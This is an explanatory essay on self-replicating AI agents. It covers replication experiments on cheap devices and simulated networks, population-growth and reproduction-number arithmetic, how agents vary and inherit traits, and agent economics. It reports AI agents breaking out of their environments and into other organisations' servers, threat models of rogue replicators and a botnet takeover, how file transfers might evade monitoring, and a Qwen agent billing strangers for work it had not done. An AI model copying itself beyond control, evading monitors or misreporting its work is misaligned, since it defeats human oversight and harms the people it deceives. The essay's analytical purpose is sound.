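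La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes a test that ran one of Google's Gemma models, with 26 billion parameters, on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes bought for about 55 dollars each. Each box held two of the model's layers, and together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At that speed, the boxes could write about 34,000 tokens in a day. A person could read that much in a couple of hours, and an agent working on a long task can use it up quickly.

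That demonstration showed that the boxes could run a model, but no model spread by itself during it. In the researchers' separate tests of spreading, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. Ordinary malware can adapt only to devices its author has prepared for.

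GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the cycle, as did stronger models, but no other open-weight model in the test did. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, though with so few trials its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100. The researchers had removed the security barrier at the entrance to each machine, and they call the result an upper bound on success in the real world.

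Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 was far too big to run on a TV box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each target. These small copies could have kept running if someone had switched off the server, but models of that size can't yet spread reliably without help. A server that makes ten such copies a day has made 300 after a month, whereas the number would grow exponentially if every copy made others.

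Freedom Bunker's article is openly hostile, and the publication suspects Anthropic of building a case against Chinese open-weight models. The article's factual caveat still matters, because the danger Anthropic describes requires a model small enough for cheap devices to become as capable as GLM-5.2. Anthropic expects this by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate, with small weight-based replicators possible soon after.

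### The arithmetic of growth

If every copy goes on making copies at a constant rate and nothing gets in the way, the population after time *t* is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where *N0* is the number of copies at the start and *T* is the time the population takes to double. With one copy at the start and a doubling time of one day, there are 1,024 copies after 10 days and more than a billion after 30.

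In a worst-case simulator published by Palisade and described by the blog Demystify, one copy becomes about 13,000 in 12 hours. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes, close to the 50 minutes that a single hop took in the experiment. The figure therefore holds only if nearly every attempt succeeds and copies never run out of targets.

The number of copies depends heavily on how often copying succeeds. Fourteen attempts of 50 minutes each fit into 12 hours. In that time, one copy becomes about 16,400 if every attempt succeeds, 4,000 if 81 per cent do, 56 if a third do, and two if 6 per cent do. These numbers assume that every copy tries each time and that nobody removes any copies.

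Epidemiologists handle removal with the reproduction number, *R*. For AI systems, *R* is the average number of new copies that one copy produces before someone removes it. If a copy makes *b* new copies a day and lasts *L* days on average, then

R = b × L

The population grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. When it grows, its doubling time is

T = 0.693 / (b − 1/L)

Suppose each copy makes a new one every two days and lasts four days. Then *R* is 2 and the population doubles about every 2.8 days. If defenders cut the average life of a copy to a day and a half, *R* falls to 0.75 and the population dies out, even though copies still make new ones at the same rate while they last.

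A replicator that copies itself faster can have a lower *R*. A copy in a well-monitored data centre that reproduces once an hour on average, but lasts only half an hour, has an *R* of 0.5. A copy on a forgotten TV box that reproduces every five days and goes unnoticed for fifty days has an *R* of 10. Anthropic's remark that a replicator might be slow, "with a doubling time of days", is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Nobody knows *R* for any AI replicator outside a laboratory. The experiments measured how often an attempt succeeds and how long it takes, which gives an estimate of *b*, but none measured *L* on machines whose owners wanted the copy gone.

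Exponential growth also ends when the hardware runs out. The usual way to write this is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K)

where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the largest number of copies that the available hardware can run. The term in brackets is the share of that capacity that is still free. Growth is almost exponential while *N* is small and slows to nothing as *N* approaches *K*. Real growth would probably slow earlier than this, because the easiest machines to reach would fill up first.

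Anthropic's estimate of *K* uses Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, without help from a replicating AI. According to Volný, a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one for every fifteen devices. The devices' combined computing power would be at most that of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Data centres commonly put eight of these chips in one server, so the two million devices would do the work of at most five servers. However, no one could switch off two million devices in people's homes the way owners could switch off five servers.

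A population starting from one copy needs about 17 doublings to reach that size. Digital Trends reports that the population would at first double in roughly a day, which would fill the network in under three weeks. The set-up times in the same study suggest slower growth. Volný reports that just getting a model to run took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. If every copy works on one new copy at a time, the larger model could not double faster than that, and 17 doublings would take between seven and fifteen weeks. A population could still grow to that size before anyone noticed, but defenders who did notice would have time to act.

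### Doubts about feasibility

The most common objection is that the targets were too easy. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the research has value but that the results would be far less frightening in a company with even medium monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, replies in the same article that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

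O'Reilly is right about what Palisade tested. A success rate on planted flaws can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed against a bank. But his reply assumes an attentive defender, which most household devices lack. Kimwolf's two million devices show that a huge amount of real hardware is about as easy to break into as the test environments, although it is also much less powerful.

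Security specialists also doubt that anyone could move such large files unnoticed. Monitoring software looks for transfers as large as 54 gigabytes leaving a company's network, and a model with a trillion parameters would be nearly forty times as large. This is a strong objection to the idea that a leading model could spread undetected from one company to another. It is weaker for small models, and weaker still for a model split across many devices. Each TV box in Anthropic's demonstration had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory and held only a fraction of the model, and a download of a gigabyte or two looks normal for a TV box. Prompt-based replicators avoid the problem because they don't need to move model files.

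The cost of running the copies is harder to get around. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report from December 2026 that draws on TechCrunch, says the main remaining obstacles are lasting access to servers and the money to pay for them. Part of the evidence for this is *RepliBench*, which tested models that were well over a year old by then, so identity checks may be less of a barrier than the report implies. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian article from the same month, adds that cost is not an absolute barrier, because a system could use stolen resources. The Toronto prototype ran on stolen resources.

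Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, suggests that unauthorised copying is more likely in places already equipped to run powerful models. The obvious place is inside an AI company, where a model would not have to rent a server, send a huge file across the internet or make do with TV boxes. None of the experiments on hijacked hardware tests this case.

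Other sceptics accept that such programs are possible but think the attention is misplaced. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents to automate known methods of attack than about an AI that escapes human control. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* finds that the most destructive worms, which spread around the world and damage data, are limited mainly by their need for rare, top-quality means of attack. On that view, skill at copying makes little difference until AI also supplies those means. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Criminal use deserves the attention, but it could also lead to an uncontrolled AI, since a replicator could keep running after the criminal who released it lost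 control of it.

Anthropic says that no fully autonomous rogue replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Sourbut (2026), who also worked on *RepliBench*, writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that full escape is still hypothetical, but that AI agents have broken out of the environments meant to hold them and have broken into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did both when they got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers have so far been able to limit such incidents by shutting down the models, as Albeu notes, but that would stop working if copies were running elsewhere.

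Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents like those could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. In November, failures at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and the bank JPMorgan Chase led to speculation that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the failures to a capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation authority and a software bug at the bank. In December, Playtech still said that models had replicated only under test conditions.

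## How copies come to differ, and what they pass on

Selection can act only on differences, and exact digital copies have none. A computer that copies a 54-gigabyte model file can run a checksum on the original and the copy, and send the file again if the results differ. A checksum is a short calculation whose result almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes.

In living things, the copying itself introduces differences. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes neural networks in which this also happens. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its own design. It copied imperfectly, and its mistakes became mutations in its offspring. Networks that recognised digits better left more offspring. Part of the inherited design set how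 much of the training went into copying, so the mutation rate could also evolve over the experiment's 6,000 generations.

Today's AI agents copy themselves with an ordinary copy command, so any differences have to come from what happens to an agent between one copy and the next.

### The parts that vary

Rana and Singh list the parts of an AI system that can carry a change into later copies, including prompts, memories, adapters, tools and code. All of these are files, so a computer can copy any changed part exactly. The parts differ much more in whether they still work in an unrelated system.

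Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, changes the model's weights, and every copy of the new file has the whole change. But one model's weights are useless inside another model with a different history. A trait can be passed between them only by training the second model on the first one's output, which reproduces the trait only approximately. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-4, a small open-weight model, while it played Pokémon Red. A stronger Gemini model corrected Gemma's weaker moves, and Gemma trained on the corrections. Untrained, Gemma made no progress from its starting point, but in the five successful runs the paper plots, it advanced through the game as training went on.

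An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without altering the original file. The most common design adds the product of two thin tables, one *d* by *r* and the other *r* by *d*, to a *d* by *d* table of weights. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, the thin tables contain 131,072 numbers and the full table about 16.8 million, so the adapter is less than 1 per cent of the size. Adapters generally work only with the model they were trained on and its close relatives, but a popular open-weight model has many descendants, and adapters can move between these lineages as small downloads.

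Merging combines whole models, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. The merged model inherits from both parents, but the parents' changes can interfere with each other, so it may be worse than either parent at that parent's speciality. Merging works best between models with a recent common ancestor. Models trained separately may store the same skill in different places, and averaging them usually produces nonsense.

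Rana and Singh report that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that fine-tunes, adapters and merges should count as the genetic material of AI. This view fits weight-based replicators, but prompt-based ones pass on only text and code.

Any language model can read a system prompt, so prompts pass easily between unrelated lineages. The text is copied exactly, but its effect may change, because one model may follow an instruction that another ignores. Memory is usually text too, though how much of it reaches a copy depends on the harness. In *Prime Agent* (2026), the harness stores instructions, facts, procedures that the agent can run, and descriptions of helper agents. Later sessions can use only the entries that someone has explicitly made global. The harness also keeps earlier versions, so a user can undo a bad change.

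Tools and code also pass between lineages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved the code of a programming agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tested the evolved code with other models. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33 per cent of a set of programming tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the original code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent. The evolved code helped the competitor's model, but much less than it helped the newer model from the same family.

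As a result, an AI agent may not have a single line of descent. It could have weights from one source, a harness from another and notes from a third, so anyone tracing its ancestry would have to trace each part separately.

### The error threshold

Random copying errors limit how much information a lineage can keep. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971. Take a sequence of *L* units, such as letters or instructions, and suppose that each has a probability *u* of being miscopied. The probability that the whole sequence is copied correctly is (1 − *u*)^*L*, which is close to e^(−*uL*) when *u* is small. If an intact sequence makes *s* times as many copies as a damaged one, it can persist only if

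s × e^(−uL) > 1, which means L < ln(s) / u

Above this length, errors build up faster than selection removes them. The intact sequence is still the fittest, but it makes too few correct copies to persist.

If an error occurs in one of every 1,000 instructions copied, and an intact program leaves twice as many offspring as a damaged one, Eigen's formula limits program length to 693 instructions (1,000 × ln 2). With one error in 2,500, the limit is about 1,730. Tierra had roughly these error rates, and the programs in Ray's two communities that died out had reached 700 to 1,400 instructions. The match is encouraging, but the twofold advantage is a guess, and the formula predicts the loss of the fittest sequence, which need not kill the whole population.

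The limit hardly matters for model files. A 54-gigabyte file contains 432 billion bits, so with the same twofold advantage it could tolerate up to one error per 620 billion bits. Files checked with checksums should easily stay below that error rate, and many single-bit errors would have no noticeable effect.

This limit could matter for an agent that rewrites its instructions from memory each time it makes a copy. Suppose it spoils one instruction in 100, and that an intact set gives the same 1.2-fold advantage as the thrifty line in the earlier example. Then *L* must be below ln(1.2)/0.01, or about 18 instructions. A longer set would decay even if every instruction in it were useful. The agent can avoid this by copying the file instead of rewriting it.

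Error-free copying prevents decay but also removes the source of new traits. Most random changes to a long program do harm, so the program lasts only if changes are rare, which makes improvement slow. A capable model can make large changes without a high rate of damage, because it can rewrite 200 lines for a reason, run tests, and repair or discard the result before making any copies. In Eigen's formula, *u* would then count only the harmful changes that get past the tests. In Evolution through Large Models, an early system of this kind, language models serve as what *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls "intelligent mutation operators".

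*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of the testing stage. A model proposes a new version of its harness, but the old version stays in use while an evaluator checks the new one. The evaluator accepts the new version only if it improves on the current task, still does what the old version did reliably, and is valid. If the tests miss a harmful change, it goes into every copy, like any other accepted change.

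### Inheritance of acquired traits

Nothing stops an AI agent from passing on what it learns, since its copies can receive the notes file it wrote while working. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that animals could also pass on traits they acquired during their lives, but biologists later rejected this as the main route of inheritance in animals. A blacksmith's children, for example, don't inherit the muscles that the blacksmith built up at work. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* expects AI agents to pass on changes deliberately, by working out which ones would help them operate better and then deploying copies with those changes.

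Anthropic tested a simple version of this in its October study of replication on cheap devices, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). Instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, read notes left by earlier instances. Digital Trends reports that the success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. This is a large gain for a model whose weights presumably never changed.

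Whether this counts as evolution depends on how the gain arose. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two possible sources. Let *z* be a trait, such as an agent's success rate, and *w* the number of copies the agent leaves. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w + E(w × Δz) / average w

The first term measures selection and is positive when agents with a higher *z* leave more copies. The second term measures what changes in transmission, including anything the copies learn from notes, because Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its copies.

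For example, suppose one agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time and makes one copy of itself, while another succeeds 60 per cent of the time and makes three. The parents' average is 50 per cent. If the copies are exact, their average is 55 per cent, and the 5-point rise is due entirely to selection. If each copy also gains 10 points from its parent's notes, the average is 65 per cent, and the extra 10 points come from learning.

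In Anthropic's experiment, as Digital Trends describes it, later instances read the notes of earlier ones, and nothing suggests that successful instances left more successors. If they didn't, the first term is zero and all 39 points come from learning. To show evolution, researchers could run many lines of notes, give successful lines more copies, and compare them with lines whose number of copies didn't depend on success. Any extra improvement in the first group would come from selection.

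The experiment is still relevant to AI evolution because it shows that a small model can pass on something useful without training. If the agents did compete, lineages that kept better notes would probably spread. Notes can also reach existing agents, including those from other lineages, so a discovery could spread faster than the lineage that made it.

Copies inherit bad notes just as easily. Karten and colleagues describe a Gemini agent playing Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of the game, in August 2025. The agent wrote itself a tool for choosing a destination from a menu, deleted an older tool, and recorded in its permanent memory that it must use the new one and "trust its output". It then called the tool in the wrong format and was stuck on one route for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours. Any copy made during that time would have started with the same bad advice.

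*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes software meant to correct such notes. When an agent finishes a task, the software uses the outcome to revise the notes the agent consulted, correcting advice that is out of date or too general. On three benchmarks, this consistently did better than other methods based on memory and reflection.

Memory does not always make much difference. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents have to identify a handwritten digit that they can only partly see. Without lasting memory, they took an average of 10.24 steps to gather information, compared with 9.91 with memory and 11.16 with both memory and feedback. Notes probably help most when the next task poses the same obstacles as the last one, so the jump from 45 to 84 per cent may not carry over to other kinds of work.

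### Systems that already vary and select their own parts

In 2023, Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Promptbreeder, which evolves a population of prompts by comparing them two at a time. A language model rewrites the higher-scoring prompt, and the new version replaces the lower-scoring one. Promptbreeder also evolves the instructions the model follows when rewriting prompts. On a standard set of school maths problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent for the best prompt from an earlier automatic method.

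The Darwin Gödel Machine varies much more than the prompt. Its agents are programs that call a fixed language model, and they rewrite their own code, including their tools and the way they approach a task. Zhang and colleagues started with an archive containing one simple agent. The software chose parents from this archive, favouring those with high scores and few existing offspring. Each parent analysed its own test results, proposed an improvement, and wrote it into the code of a new agent. The software discarded any new agent that could no longer edit code and added the rest to the archive.

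After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The evolved agents edited parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and made several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

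Comparison runs suggest that both self-modification and the archive mattered. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed. When each round had to build on the latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56, so a stricter rule that kept only improvements would have eliminated that lineage. The SWE-bench run was slow, producing roughly six new agents a day for about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues paid significant fees for the models.

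*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. An agent with a mediocre score of its own can therefore still be a good parent. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while it works on a task.

Continual Harness also makes its changes during a task. At regular intervals, a "refiner" checks the record of recent play for failures, such as walking in circles, and edits the agent's prompt, helper agents, skills and memory. It keeps useful skills and deletes helpers that haven't proved productive. The refiner is the same model as the agent, in a different role, so the model evaluates its own work.

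Karten and colleagues tested this on Pokémon Emerald with three models from Google's Gemini 3 family. They counted how many of 31 milestones each model reached and what the run cost:

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refined harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

The Pro figures come from a harness that started from scratch, and the Flash figures come from one that started with an earlier run's results and kept changing. Flash's results varied widely between runs, so its three-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. Flash-Lite's edits made its results worse, much as harmful mutations would. This supports the view that directed rewriting escapes the error threshold only if the model is good enough.

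Refinements also carried over to new games. On Pokémon Red, agents that inherited a harness from an earlier run and kept refining it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that started from scratch. On Emerald, inheritance made little difference for Pro, whose runs with an inherited harness cost $110 to $140. Agents also come to depend on what they have saved. In Karten's follow-up, also titled *Continual Harness*, 62 per cent of the agent's actions came from saved skills across 25 games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles.

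Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness in support of the assessments they propose. The system supplies directed variation and inheritance, but it has no population in which some agents leave more copies than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine has such a population, and Zhang and colleagues acted as its breeders. They chose the benchmarks, ran every agent in isolation, and fixed the rule for choosing parents, which the agents could not edit. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, some later systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. That gives them more control over how they vary, but people still decide what counts as success and pay for the computing.

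## What AI systems compete for, and which ones persist

Researchers paid for all the computing that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents used, so none of the agents could run out of money. Outside an experiment, somebody has to pay for every running copy, and a copy stops running if nobody pays for it.

### What an AI population lives on

In Tierra, programs competed for memory and processor time, which Ray's software allocated. AI agents need other resources too, and many different parties control the supply.

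| Resource | What an agent uses it for | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Running the model and harness | Cloud companies, model providers, owners of private hardware |
| Energy | Powering and cooling that hardware | Electricity suppliers and whoever pays the hardware's bill |
| Money | Renting servers, buying model calls | Customers, sponsors, banks, holders of cryptocurrency keys |
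| User attention | Finding customers, staying switched on | Users, and the platforms that rank and limit posts |
| Data | Doing tasks, keeping a memory, further training | Website owners, employers, users |
| Accounts and permissions | Logging in, publishing, spending, opening files | Platforms, banks, employers and users |

Money buys most of the other items, but an agent with plenty of it can still fail an identity check, and a platform can close the account through which it finds customers. An agent can avoid banks by using a cryptocurrency wallet, because whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend from it, but the agent still depends on the owners of the hardware it runs on. *On the Day They Experience* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a speculative essay, describes today's AI systems as "more like renters than owners". It imagines open markets in which many small owners rent out machines, so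 that no single owner could cut an agent off, though each machine would still belong to somebody.

AI agents seem to compete for permissions, such as the right to assign work, even when their survival doesn't depend on them. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six identical agents into each of 24 small simulated worlds. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out at zero. New energy came only from three security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. In some worlds the agents elected an agent to hand out the puzzles, and the winners gave themselves more of the work than a random draw would have. In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents there gave each other energy only once, compared with 41 times in the matching worlds, but they still held 89 contested elections for the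 right to assign work.

### Earnings, costs and copies

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write down the condition for an agent to support itself. Over some period, such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Even an idle agent costs money to run. Many agents wake on a timer to look for work, and the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless points out that every wake-up uses paid computing. An agent that has saved more than the price of a new copy can start to copy itself.

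Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns $12 a day on average, costs $10 a day to run, and needs $60 to give a copy a server and a starting balance. Its daily surplus of $2 pays for a copy every 30 days. If such agents last 90 days before someone shuts them down, each leaves three copies, so the reproduction number *R* is 3. If they last 20 days, *R* is 0.67, and the lineage dies out even though every member makes a profit. Small changes in price also have large effects on *R*. If earnings drop by a tenth, to $10.80, the surplus shrinks to $0.80 and a copy takes 75 days to pay for, so *R* for agents that last 90 days falls from 3 to 1.2.

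An agent that is profitable on average can still go broke through bad luck. Suppose it saves its surplus, starts with a balance *B*, and gains *m* a day on average, with a standard deviation of *s* from day to day. Its chance of ever running out of money is roughly

e^(−2mB/s²)

If *m* is $2 and *s* is $20, an agent that starts with $100 has a 37 per cent chance of going broke, and one that starts with $300 has a 5 per cent chance. An agent that spends every surplus on copies keeps its reserve small, which shortens its expected life.

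Qu and colleagues expect early developers to earn money from copies by making them share a wallet with the developer or hand over part of their surplus. Such payments slow the lineage's growth. In the example, an agent that gives up half its surplus needs 60 days instead of 30 to fund a copy. Lineages that paid nothing would outgrow it, unless the developer provided something useful in return.

The break-even condition matters for agents that have neither a sponsor nor stolen hardware. Most agents today have a person or company paying their bills, and a replicator running on stolen hardware has almost none.

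### Competitive exclusion and a ten-cent safety check

When several variants live on one scarce resource, the variant that can live on the least displaces the others. The ecologist David Tilman's explanation is that every species needs a minimum level of the resource for its births to balance its deaths. (Ecologists write this level *R\**, which is unrelated to the reproduction number.) The species with the lowest minimum keeps growing after the others have stopped, and it uses up the resource until too little is left for them.

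Species can coexist if they run short of different things. In experiments that Tilman published in 1977, one freshwater alga did better when phosphate was scarce and another when silicate was scarce. Both survived when he supplied the two nutrients in intermediate proportions, but one displaced the other at more extreme proportions.

In the newsletter alexwasburne, a mathematical biologist applies Tilman's rule to AI tools, with customers as the scarce resource. In an illustration with invented numbers, two agents sell the same task, such as checking an invoice. The quick agent spends $0.90 per task, while the careful agent spends $1.00 because it adds $0.10 of safety checks.

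At a price of $1.20 per task, both agents make a profit and use it to fund copies of themselves. As the copies compete for the same customers, the price falls. At $1.00, the careful agent only breaks even, while the quick agent still makes $0.10 per task and keeps multiplying until the price reaches $0.90. At that price, the careful agent loses $0.10 on every task, so a reserve of $50 lasts for 500 tasks. This happens if buyers can't tell which agent runs safety checks, even if they have nothing against the checks.

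Now suppose that buyers can tell the quick agent from the careful one. The quick agent makes a mistake that costs the buyer $20 in one task out of 100, and the careful agent's checks reduce that to one in 1,000. The expected loss per task is $0.20 with the quick agent and $0.02 with the careful one. Including these losses, the quick agent costs the buyer $1.10 and the careful one $1.02, so the quick agent loses its customers. But the difference is only $0.08, so a buyer is better off not verifying a task if doing so would cost more than that. Verification also doesn't help the careful agent if somebody else bears the $20 loss, because the buyer then has no reason to pay the extra $0.10.

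Compulsory checks can also protect outsiders. If every seller has to run them, nobody can stay in business charging less than $1.00, and competition moves to other costs. A seller that secretly skips the checks still gains $0.10 per task, so the expected penalty per task must exceed $0.10. If inspectors examine one task in 1,000, the penalty must exceed $100, which an agent with $50 in its wallet can't pay.

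### When competition leaves one kind, and when it leaves many

When sellers differ only in cost, one kind tends to take over the market. Differences between buyers can keep more than one kind in business. If 30 per cent of buyers verify quality and the rest look only at price, careful agents keep about 30 per cent of the market and quicker, cheaper agents keep the rest.

Specialist models can survive for a similar reason. The newsletter's author expects small models that do one job well to win because they use less computing, which is close to Krueger's view. Whether they do depends on how many tasks share the development cost. Suppose adapting a small model to one kind of task costs $5,000 and saves $0.02 per task compared with a general model. The small model pays for itself after 250,000 tasks. If the general model gets cheaper and the saving shrinks to $0.005, it takes a million tasks.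 Cheaper general models would therefore displace specialist models first in jobs with few tasks, which supports Au's expectation of fewer specialised products. Krueger's expectation would hold better for jobs that customers need done in huge numbers.

Competition can also have different outcomes for different parts of an agent. Training a leading model costs so much that only a very large market can support it, whereas a system prompt costs almost nothing to write and might need only fifty customers. Competition could easily leave many different prompts and harnesses built on a few models. A fault in one of those models would then affect thousands of agents that look unrelated.

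AI markets may change too quickly for one kind of agent to exclude its rivals. If one kind grows 5 per cent a week faster than its rival, it needs about 94 weeks to go from half the market to 99 per cent. Developers release new models every few months, so the cheapest agent can change long before then. Ecologists have similarly proposed that dozens of plankton species can live on the same few nutrients in one lake because conditions change before any one species can displace the others.

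### Spore.fun, a live trial

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a program that could fund and copy itself. The researchers ran it in 2022 on a test network, where the currency is worthless. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the computing provider Phala Network launched on 25 December 2024, used real money.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes a system in which each agent was a language model with a memory, an account on the social network X, and its own tradable cryptocurrency token. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, and paid the rent from its token funds. An agent could have two offspring when its tokens reached a total value of $500,000. People who held the parent's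 tokens voted on what the offspring would be like and what they would do. An agent died if its value fell below a set level.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers. They report that a parent agent could have "one or more" offspring, which inherited its settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted.

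The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. Successive generations therefore averaged 2, 3, 0.67 and 0.25 offspring per agent, so from the third generation on, the agents no longer replaced themselves. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were dead. The original agent was still running, with tokens worth $1.1 million in total and about $114,000 in its wallet.

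Hu and Rong blame much of the trouble on "snipers", bots or traders that watch for new tokens. Whenever a parent launched a token for its offspring, snipers immediately bought the initial supply and left little for anyone else. This ruined the first launches. The developers then spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained. A later version launched candidates at random times, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and announced a token's address only once the trading looked normal. Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race. But programmers made the improvements on the agents' side, so the arms race is weak evidence that the agents themselves were evolving.

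Adam and Eve came closest to a natural experiment. They had identical code, but after about two weeks of different conversations, Adam posted that he wanted no human involvement in his offspring's design, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different contents of the agents' memories. Tong turned the split into two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would have no protection from snipers, while Eve's would accept people's proposals and set aside fixed shares of their funds. Both lines were dead by May, so the comparison provides little evidence about which rules worked better.

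Spore.fun had variation and heredity, but the field study does not show that inherited traits determined which agents reproduced. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they launched; the agents can hardly have done anything to earn it by then. Phala says profitability decides survival, but the agents reproduced according to the price of their tokens. That price depends largely on what buyers think other buyers will pay, so an agent could reproduce without doing anything useful.

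Sealed hardware also protected only one of the resources the agents needed. Another was access to X, which limits accounts to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer tools. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent.

### Speculation and real earnings

The first AI agents to get rich did so in much the same way. Terminal of Truths, for example, was an art project that posted on X. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and Hu and Rong report that a token associated with it reached a total value of $1 billion in December 2024. This kind of money can keep an agent running for years, but it doesn't show that the agent can sell its work.

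Speculative money is also very unevenly spread. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that one, Virtuals Protocol, accounted for about 90 per cent of their total value, while most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million. The paper concludes that agents seeking the highest returns currently speculate in tokens instead of providing services. One alternative it describes, Recall, ranks agents by their results in contests that anyone can check. Such rankings would help buyers verify quality, but calling Recall "ungameable", as the paper does, seems optimistic when 32-byte programs have evolved to behave differently in tests.

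Agents also often talk about money. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classified 18 per cent of what agents posted on Moltbook as being about tokens, trading and markets. One agent there said that the agent economy had already arrived.

Several projects in 2026 tested whether agents could pay their own bills. Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced in February, starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and pays all its costs from it. Wen's definition of an automaton includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains that a profitable automaton can use its surplus to create and fund a copy, but reports no earnings. The project's own cloud service runs on servers that Wen buys, so its agents would still depend on a person for hosting.

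The trials with published accounts went badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven leading models that each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue and had cost nearly $3,200, including about $2,800 for model calls, or some $130 per agent per day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Another model, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. Three days is very little time to start a business, however, and the costs exceeded the $2,100 the agents had between them, so someone else must have covered part of the bill.

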